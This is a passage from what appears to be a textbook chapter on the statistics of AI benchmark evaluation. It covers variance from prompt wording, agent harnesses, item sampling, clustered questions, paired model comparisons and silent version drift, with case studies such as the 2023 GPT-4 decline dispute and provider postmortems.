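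Human annotators then checked Gemma-2's written answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions. On 86% of the questions, its answer was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On the other 14%, whether it was right depended on the template, even though the average over the whole benchmark barely moved. Wording therefore interacted with item but had almost no general effect. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the sampled questions got the same verdict under every template. A tester who tries one hard question in one wording may therefore get a result that depends on the phrasing, even if the model's benchmark score doesn't.

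Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found a related problem in many earlier studies, which used bare prompts in the style of the original GPT-3 paper. These prompts neither described the task nor listed the permitted answers. For each of three tasks, they compared ten bare prompts with ten that gave full instructions, using six Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, the basic version of Llama 3.1 averaged 43.6% with the bare prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points between prompts. Full instructions raised the average to 57.0% and cut the standard deviation to 0.6 points.

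Those scores came from comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. After a bare prompt, each of these often had a probability between one in a hundred thousand and one in a thousand, so the grader was comparing answers that the model would hardly ever have given. Full instructions had mixed effects on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and generally lowered accuracy in classifying news. Worked examples helped more consistently. With the bare prompts, two examples per category raised the instruction-trained Llama 3.1's score on the sentiment task from 84.8% to 95.1% and reduced the standard deviation from 4.0 points to 0.4. All six models are small and now old, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they help explain why the early estimates were so large.

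### When a rewording is still the same question

How much of the variance comes from wording depends on which rewordings a tester allows. Romanou and colleagues accept any change that keeps the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. A language model checked 2,400 questions with damaged words against this rule and rejected five. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can break the rule by changing a question's logic.

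Messing's stricter rule requires the wordings to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Some of the templates used by Hua and colleagues would fail this test because they switch from lettered to numbered options.

A change of format can even make a question unanswerable. Many testers have shown models the ARC answer options one at a time and scored each separately. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) classes 31% of the ARC-Challenge questions as hardly answerable in this form because the model can't compare the options. For example, a model can't tell whether a brick is the heaviest of several objects without seeing the others.

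The right rule depends on the universe of generalization. A test should include typing errors if the claim is about helping people who type quickly on their phones, but not if the claim is about solving carefully edited exam questions, because the errors would make the test measure something else.

### The fifth MMLU wording

Messing's study of MMLU tested three models on 200 questions, using four wordings and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. Average accuracy varied only between 83.9% and 85.3% across the four wordings, and the terms involving wording together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Most of the rest came from differences between questions.

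The study originally had a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. A length limit cut off many of the responses to it. If Messing had counted these as wrong answers, the share of variance due to wording would have been 70%. Assuming that the other components stayed the same size, the wording variance would have grown more than eightyfold and the standard error by about 80%. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports an earlier case of the problem, in which Claude 3 replied in complete sentences until the testers added "Answer with only a single letter."

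Messing excludes the fifth wording because it breaks the rule about answer format. This seems right for a claim about what the models know, since a response that stops too early doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. But if the claim is about a product that imposes the same length limit on users who don't ask for a letter, the failures are real, and leaving them out would hide most of the risk.

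Removing wordings after seeing the scores is also risky, because a tester could make almost any model look robust that way. Testers can guard against this by writing down the rule for equivalence before running the test and reporting the result with and without any wording they exclude. Messing reports both results.

The 2.7% depends on how many questions the test uses. About nine tenths of the variance of the average came from terms that shrink as a tester adds questions. With ten times as many questions and the same four wordings, the share due to wording could rise to about 15%, even though wording would add no more variance than before. The 2.7% is compatible with the "roughly half" that Romanou and colleagues found, because their figure describes single answers to questions that often contained typing errors or padding, and the 2.7% describes an average over 200 questions in four tidy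 wordings.

### The harness as an agent's wording

An agent gets many of its instructions from the harness, so Messing treats each harness as another wording. The comparison is useful, but harnesses are much harder to treat as equivalent than prompt wordings are. The second debugging tester's coding tool let the model run the server and see it freeze, whereas a model in a chat window could only read the code. Being able to run the server helps with the task itself, so switching harnesses here would not count as rephrasing under any rule that requires the content to stay constant.

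The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) cites leaderboard entries for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5 scored 33.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of 50 software issues in one harness and 34% in another.

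Part of such a gap may come from the test's limits on time and computing. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to another harness, Terminus 2, lowered its score on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so they conclude that the model had run short of time rather than lacked the ability. Memory matters a little too. When Anthropic gave agents five times the baseline memory on 227 software problems, scores rose by 1.54 points.

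In small comparisons, run noise can also look like a harness effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness changed a model's score by as many as four tasks, but repeating one model-harness combination exactly, at temperature zero, changed its score by two.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separate the general effect of a harness from its interaction with the model. They define a measure of how well two harnesses agree on the ranking of models. With many tasks, it approaches

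σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mh)]

where σ²(m) is the variance between models and σ²(mh) is the interaction between model and harness. The general effect of the harness doesn't appear, because it cannot change the order. Across nine benchmarks, their estimates ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are rough. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from nearly zero to 0.58.

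More tasks would not have made the ranking of models much more reliable. On Online-Mind2Web, even an unlimited number would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. In the same data, rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, have a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also estimate an 84% probability that, after setting aside general differences in performance, which tasks an agent solves depends more on its harness than on its model.

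Some published measures combine effects that a reader may want to separate. *MedicalHarness* (2026), for example, defines a "harness share" that adds the general effect of the harness to its interaction with the model, although it also reports the interaction separately. The combined figure suits an absolute claim about one model, since both effects change its score, but it overstates how much a change of harness would affect a ranking of models.

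### Evidence that the harness matters less

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects for three open-weight models, each run in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. One harness offered a single command-line tool and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the other two had more tools and no such limit. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. The third model, Inkling, varied more, from 84.1% to 91.6%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a harness to help, so the result may not hold for harder tasks.

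The harness accounted for 0.29% of the variance of single results and its interaction with the model for 0.36%, compared with 31.7% for the task. Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation due to tasks but not the variation due to the harness. In a model's average score over 642 tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model produce a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, while tasks and runs produce a standard error of about 0.9 points. The harness therefore affects the average about twice as much as the sampling of tasks and runs does, mainly because of Inkling.

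### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 reanalysis

Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six harnesses. When the models are ranked by their scores in the Terminus 2 harness, the leaderboard's published 95% intervals separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs, but the intervals in the reanalysis overlap for all 16.

The harness accounts for only part of the change. The published intervals cover only run noise, as Wang complained. Messing also includes task sampling and the interaction between model and harness. Task sampling matters a good deal because there are so few tasks. For a model that solves about half of them, the even split between item and run variance suggested in the previous section gives a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points from the tasks alone.

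Still, the interaction between model and harness is of similar size, with an estimated standard deviation of 3.5 points. If it affects two models independently, it alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 4.9 points and a 95% interval of almost 10 points on either side. A reader comparing two models in a single harness would therefore need a gap of about 10 points to be confident that their order would hold in other harnesses of the same kind, even with unlimited tasks and runs. Terminal-Bench has since changed and is now at version 4.0, so the estimate may not hold for the current tasks.

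This uncertainty doesn't apply to a claim about which model does better in Terminus 2 itself, because the harness is then a fixed facet. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* discusses a "locked-harness" protocol, in which every model runs in the same software. This removes the general effect of the harness from the comparison, but the chosen harness may still suit one model better than another. The harness is then a hidden facet, and that advantage can't be distinguished from greater ability.

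## Item choice: how far a score extends beyond the questions asked

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. The score could describe how well the model does on those 200 questions, or how well it would do on all the questions someone might reasonably have written for the same test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. In generalizability theory terms, items are a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for generalized accuracy.

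### One score, two margins of error

The average score estimates both generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy, but its error variance differs between the two. For generalized accuracy, with n items and K runs on each, the error variance is the sum of the item and run terms introduced earlier, Var(x)/n + E[σᵢ²]/(nK). For benchmark accuracy, only the run term remains, because repeating the test would use the same questions. Enough runs can therefore bring the error in benchmark accuracy close to zero.

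Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, shows wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond. It also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

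Suppose model A beats model B by 4 percentage points on 200 questions, with ten runs per question. Each model's run variance averages 0.1, and the gap between their success rates has a variance of 0.1 across questions. For benchmark accuracy, the error variance of the difference is (0.1 + 0.1)/2,000, which gives a standard error of 1 point and a 95% interval from 2 to 6 points. For generalized accuracy, the error variance also includes 0.1/200 for the choice of questions, which raises the standard error to 2.4 points and widens the interval to −0.8 to 8.8 points. A is almost certainly better on these 200 questions, but B could still be better on questions of this kind in general. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the interval would still include zero.

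The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. According to NIST, this interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because the formula counts differences between questions as error.

Keller and colleagues also used generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, the method sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the AI model's capability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. The method gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond, but it requires extra assumptions. The simplest form, for instance, assumes that the same questions are hard for every AI model.

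The method also separates item variance from run variance. Some of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, Penguins had more consistent results when the same question was rerun, but accuracy varied more between questions. For a model that scores 83% on both tasks, the total variance of a single answer is about 0.14 on each, but item variance makes up more of it in Penguins. Rerunning the questions would therefore improve an estimate of generalized accuracy more for Formal Fallacies than for Penguins.

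Testers can't easily correct for their choice of items by judging how hard each one is. The difficulty of GPQA Diamond questions for the 22 models was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, the second debugging tester's sense that a frozen web server is a hard problem is weak evidence of how hard it is for a model.

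### How psychologists came to treat items as random

Herbert H. Clark named the underlying mistake in a 1973 article, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers would test many people on a short list of words and then draw conclusions about language in general. They accounted for how results might differ with other people, but not with other words.

Suppose an experimenter compares how fast people read ten nouns and ten verbs. In the language as a whole, nouns and verbs take equally long on average, but individual words vary with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. By chance, the averages of the two lists will differ by an amount with a standard deviation of about 22 milliseconds. If the experimenter tests so many people that the standard error due to people is only 5 milliseconds, any difference above 10 milliseconds will look significant, which will happen about two times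 in three instead of the intended one in twenty. Testing more people makes the problem worse, because it gives a more precise estimate of the accidental difference between these two lists.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found errors of a similar size when they simulated the two tests that researchers commonly used. One test treats only people as random and the other only items. In extreme cases, both tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Two other tests, which treat both people and items as random, avoided this but were very conservative when items varied little, so they would miss some real effects.

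The same mistake appears in brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many make essentially the same comparison with pictures or sounds. Treating the stimuli as random in the analysis made the standardized effects much smaller. The paper's proposed remedy is to use more stimuli.

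Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2020) extends the argument to tasks, research sites and anything else over which a researcher means to generalize. Its main requirement is that a verbal claim and the statistics behind it refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Psychologists often fail to meet this requirement because they treat only their participants as a random sample. In AI testing, a claim usually concerns one or two named models, which are rightly treated as fixed, and the tester wants to generalize over items, wordings and harnesses. By Yarkoni's standard, the claim "this model can debug code" needs a margin of error that accounts for the choice of bugs, unlike the narrower claim "this model solved 160 of these 200 bugs".

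### Benchmark questions are not random draws

Nobody has a list of all possible debugging problems to sample from. Benchmark builders write problems or collect the ones they can find, then discard any that look unsuitable. Miller describes the population of questions behind a benchmark as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and a critic can reasonably ask what a standard error means if the sampling it assumes never took place.

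People who quote benchmark scores are usually already generalizing beyond the questions in the test. If they leave out the item variance, they in effect assume that any other set of questions would have given the same average. Treating the items as random requires a weaker assumption, that the unseen questions vary about as much as the ones in the test. The resulting interval shows how far the score might move if the test's creators assembled another set in the same way. It is best read as a minimum, since it doesn't cover any bias in how they choose questions.

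*Validity*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, separates two inferences from a score. The first extends the score from the questions asked to other questions drawn in the same way. The second extends it to the ability itself, including other task formats and the conditions in which people will use the model. A standard error for items covers only the first inference, so the tester needs evidence that the questions represent the ability to support the second.

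A benchmark score is not a reliable guide to performance on a larger pool of questions if the builder selected the benchmark's questions by looking at models' results. Suppose models A and B each solve 60% of a large pool. Each model solves the same questions on every run, and whether A solves a question is unrelated to whether B does. A builder who wants a hard benchmark keeps only the questions that A failed. A now scores zero and B scores 60%, although they do equally well on the full pool. The standard error would not reflect this bias, and adding more questions selected in the same way would not reduce it.

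Sometimes the items really are fixed. Wang gives the example of an important open problem, where people care about that problem and not about a population of similar ones. A single success is then convincing because it was so unlikely beforehand. Wang adds that a test made of such problems has to meet the ordinary statistical standard after the first surprising success.

### When a weaker model solves what a stronger one fails

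Suppose models A and B each make one attempt at the same 164 programming problems, with these invented results:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| A fails | 14 | 60 | 74 |
| Total | 77 | 87 | 164 |

A has the higher score, but B solved 14 problems that A failed. Someone who happened to test both models on just one of those 14 would report that B is the better programmer.

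Run noise alone could produce this apparent interaction between model and item. Under the U-shaped distribution of success rates that Wang found on most benchmarks, two runs of a single model that solves half the items would give opposite results on about a quarter of them. For 164 problems, that is about 41, and A and B disagree on exactly 41. Only repeated runs can show whether there is an interaction on a particular item. If A solved a problem on 1 of 20 runs and B solved it on 18 of 20, luck would not be a plausible explanation.

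Interactions can arise because two models learned different things. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates a profile of finer abilities for each of 41 models from one benchmark, then uses each profile to predict which questions that model will answer correctly on another benchmark. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method identifies the one the model got right about 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that only recognized which questions are hard for every model would also beat 50%, so the result doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from differences between the models' profiles.

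A faulty question can have the same effect. If the answer key is wrong, a strong model loses the mark for a correct answer, while a weaker one may gain it by making the same mistake as the key. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend looking for items on which success is weakly, negatively or not at all related to success on the rest of the benchmark. The cause can be an error in the key, a quirk of formatting or a question that leaked into a model's training data. The check needs each model's result on each item, so they want testers to publish those results and have set up a repository for them, OpenEval. Wang cautions that when each question has been answered only a few times, run noise can make it impossible to tell reliably which questions are at fault.

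Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, as Wang's data for SWE-bench Verified and MATH500 show. Wang attributes this to similar training data and methods. The interaction between model and question may be larger for models that differ more.

### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far assume that each question is a separate draw. Many benchmarks instead contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

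Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the usual squared standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the total if the model scored above its average on both questions or below its average on both, and subtracts if it scored above average on one and below on the other. If questions within a group are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes. If a model gets the same score on every question in a group, each group counts as a single question.

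Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models on DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The last column below is the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision, found by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
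|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost four times as many questions as MGSM, but its effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is only about one and a half times as large. When all groups have m questions and the scores of any two questions in a group have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance of the average score by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Each MGSM problem appears in ten versions, so a standard error 1.88 times as large as it would be for independent questions implies a correlation of about 0.28. If all ten versions of a problem always got the same result, the standard error would be √10, or 3.16, times as large.

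The correction can change a conclusion. In Miller's example with two fictional models, "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" on MGSM by 78.0% to 75.3%. With the usual standard errors of 0.9 points each, the 2.7-point gap is just significant. After Miller allows for the groups and compares the models question by question, the 95% interval runs from a 6.1-point lead for Dreadnought to a 0.7-point lead for Galleon, so the gap is no longer significant. The groups matter only for generalized accuracy, because the choice of passages or problems adds no error to a claim about these exact questions.

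### Comparing two models question by question

When two models answer the same items, an unpaired comparison uses only each model's overall score and standard error. A paired comparison uses the difference between the models' scores on each item. In the table of 164 problems, A's score minus B's is +1 on 27 problems, −1 on 14 and zero on the other 123. Both methods give an average difference of 13/164, or 7.9 percentage points, but the standard error is 5.5 points unpaired and 3.9 paired. The 95% interval is −2.9 to 18.7 points unpaired and 0.4 to 15.5 paired, so only the paired interval excludes zero.

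The gain comes from the last term of

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where A and B stand for the two models' scores on an item. Easy items raise both scores and hard items lower both, which makes the covariance positive.

Wang considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each answer then has a variance of 0.25, so the standard error of one model's score is √(0.25/164), or about 4 points. The standard error of the unpaired difference between the models is √2 times as large, or 5.5 points, so the smallest significant gap is 1.96 times that, or 11 points.

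Splitting the variance shows why pairing and averaging work so well together. We use the same U-shaped distribution, under which half of each model's variance comes from items and half from runs. In the table below, the standard errors and gaps are Wang's, except the 5.5, which Wang rounds to 6. We calculated the two variance columns from the distribution and those standard errors.

| Comparison | Item variance of the difference | Run variance of the difference | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
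|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, average of many runs | 0.25 | near 0 | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.25 | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, average of many runs | 0.02 to 0.07 | near 0 | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging over runs removes the run variance, and pairing removes most of the item variance. Each source accounts for half of the variance, so either step alone lowers the smallest observed gap that would count as significant only to 8 points. Doing both leaves mainly the interaction between model and item. If the true gap were exactly the smallest that would count as significant, a test would detect it only about half the time.

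Pairing helps more when the two models' results on individual items are more strongly correlated. In Miller's example, both models' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no run noise. Each model's variance is 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the paired difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, half the 1/6 it would be without pairing. Miller's paper gives 1/9 because of an arithmetic slip, which carries over into its estimate that a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The correct figure under the same assumptions is about 730.

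Pairing two systems on the same items doesn't remove every error from the comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with benchmarks graded by language models, includes an error term for graders that favour one system over another. That term shrinks only when the tester adds graders, however many items the systems share.

A reader who has only two published scores can't calculate the covariance. Wang's rule of thumb is that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If two models each answered the same 500 items once and scored near 50%, a gap of less than about 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. The rule doesn't apply to the two debugging testers, because they have no items in common to pair.

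## Version drift: when the model behind a name changes

The first debugging tester used the product in March and the second in June. In between, the provider could have changed any of the parts below while keeping the name.

| What changes | Typical example |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Further training makes the model refuse more requests |
| System prompt | A new instruction asks for shorter answers |
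| Routing | The service starts sending some requests to a smaller model |
| Reasoning effort | The default amount of reasoning before an answer drops from high to medium |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory |
| Tools | A coding agent gets a new tool for editing files |
| Serving software | A fault makes the software skip the most likely token |

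*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds to this list hardware, caching and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Strictly speaking, the system prompt and tools belong to the harness, but a product name such as Claude Code covers both the harness and the model.

Providers do not intend every change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

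### Lasting changes and bad days

A service can also vary from day to day without changing permanently, for instance because busy servers process requests in larger batches. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks and found that the probabilities of its first token fluctuated around a stable average. Stanford AIMS Lab treats this kind of drift as an occasion facet, like the day a pupil sits an exam.

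Suppose a tester reruns the same n items, K times each, on d days before a suspected change and d days after it. The difficulty of the items cancels out. If we ignore interactions between items and days, the error variance of the difference between the two averages is

2[σ²(o)/d + E[σᵢ²]/(dnK)]

where σ²(o) is the variance between days within one version. A lasting change doesn't appear in the formula because it is what the difference estimates. Only more days reduce the first term.

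For example, suppose a test has 500 items, a day-to-day standard deviation of 1 percentage point and a run variance of 0.1 per answer. Ten runs on a single day before a suspected change and ten on a single day after it give a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference. Spreading each set of ten runs over ten days reduces this to 0.8 points. A tester who used single days and counted only run noise would calculate 0.6 points and report a change in about four out of ten comparisons where there was no lasting change.

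On some services, changes are detected so often that a before-and-after comparison isn't useful. When Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2, almost every check of DeepInfra's service in November 2025 registered as a change, while the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable throughout. For a service as unstable as DeepInfra's was that month, a tester would do better to sample on many days and report the spread.

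### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this by comparing the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate versions, so nobody disputed that the model had changed, but how it had changed was still in question.

Their best-known test asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, but all 500 numbers in the first version of the paper were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that when every question has the same correct answer, a test can't distinguish skill from a habit of giving that answer. On 500 composite numbers,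 they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The models listed the possible divisors but mostly didn't check them, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's view both versions were equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 composites of their own. Their published breakdown of the answers gives these accuracies:

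| Version | Primes | Composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because the items were easier. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which about 95% have such a factor and more than half are even. The two versions were therefore "equally bad" on hard composites but not on composites in general. On the wider set, the March version could often tell primes from composites, but the June version could not under this prompt.

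That still doesn't show a lost capability. The average response shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the request to reason and just answered. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points, from 59.6%, but made almost no difference in June. This is an interaction between version and wording. To support a claim about what the June version could do, researchers would need to test other wordings, including some that got it to reason. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor said there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out.

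On the coding test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the grading penalized this attempt to be helpful without checking whether the code itself was correct.

Other results were mixed. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required combining several facts, but fell from 86.6% to 82.1% on medical exam questions. GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number test. I think Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the headline claim. They also conceded that users had a real grievance, because a workflow that depends on a particular prompt can break even if the model still has the capability.

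### What providers have found in their own services

Companies' reports on their own faults are better evidence of silent changes. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the servers that run Claude. The company's April 2026 report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces another wave of complaints to three changes in its coding product.

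| What happened | Dates | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | 5 August to early September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Servers inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters, or errors in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most likely token | From 25 August until 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
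| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default, as most did |
| Claude Code discarded its earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| A new system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |

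The 2025 routing fault shows how an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded 20 percentage points less often. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points, which few benchmarks could detect. Even in the worst hour, it would fall by only 3.2 points. But routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and a user could have had a whole conversation with the wrong server. Ten runs in that conversation would provide much less evidence about the model than ten independent runs.

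The effect also depended on how people accessed the model. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. None of the three changes in 2026 affected Anthropic's API, which programs use to call the model directly. Testing Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would therefore have missed problems that someone using Claude Code might have had.

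Users noticed both sets of problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. In 2025 the company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which things went wrong. In 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its pre-release evaluations showed no harm from the length limit, but one evaluation in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop. The company credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with leading it to the faults. It doesn't give the share of traffic affected.

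InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing towards editing straight away. Her findings fit the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's report doesn't confirm every finding. InfoQ also mentions complaints that Claude Code hands subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect. Users can tell when this happens only from detailed logs.

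### Complaints without a large fault

Complaints alone don't establish that a model has changed. The programmer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off, though he also criticized OpenAI for not publishing release notes.

OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. The team traced reported conversations to the hardware that had served them, tested each type of hardware, and reran evaluations on successive releases of the program. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports smaller problems but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also relying more on compaction, in which the model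 summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary, and accuracy fell with each compaction. People's results can therefore get worse because they use the product differently, even if the version stays the same.

The investigation didn't catch everything. According to the developer johnzfitch's timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a fault in how the program started had shipped on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and went unreported until January 2026. Finding no large fault lowers the odds that one exists, but how much depends on what the investigators were able to test.

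### Snapshots and anchor items

A tester can avoid some drift by using a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a name that always points to the latest model. This should keep the weights the same, but the provider can still change the servers or introduce a fault. The tester also has to record the harness, its system prompt and the reasoning effort.

Testers can detect changes that a snapshot doesn't prevent by rerunning a fixed set of anchor items with the same wordings, settings and grader, then comparing the results item by item, as in a paired comparison of two models. With a run variance of 0.1 and no day-to-day variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop requires about 1,750 answers before and 1,750 after, for example 350 items with five runs each. A drop of that size would rarely explain why two single attempts gave opposite results, but it could easily change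 the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Running a downloaded model alongside, on the tester's own unchanged set-up, also helps, because if its score changes too, the cause is probably in the harness or the grader.

Anchor items need variety. The 500 primes clearly showed that GPT-4 had changed, but because they all had the same correct answer, a shift in the answer the model tended to give looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

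### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Benchmarks are an expensive way to check whether a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues instead send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this request in two periods, average each token's log probability within each period, and then average the absolute differences across tokens. To check whether the resulting gap is unusual, they use a permutation test, which shuffles the requests between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one. In trials on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

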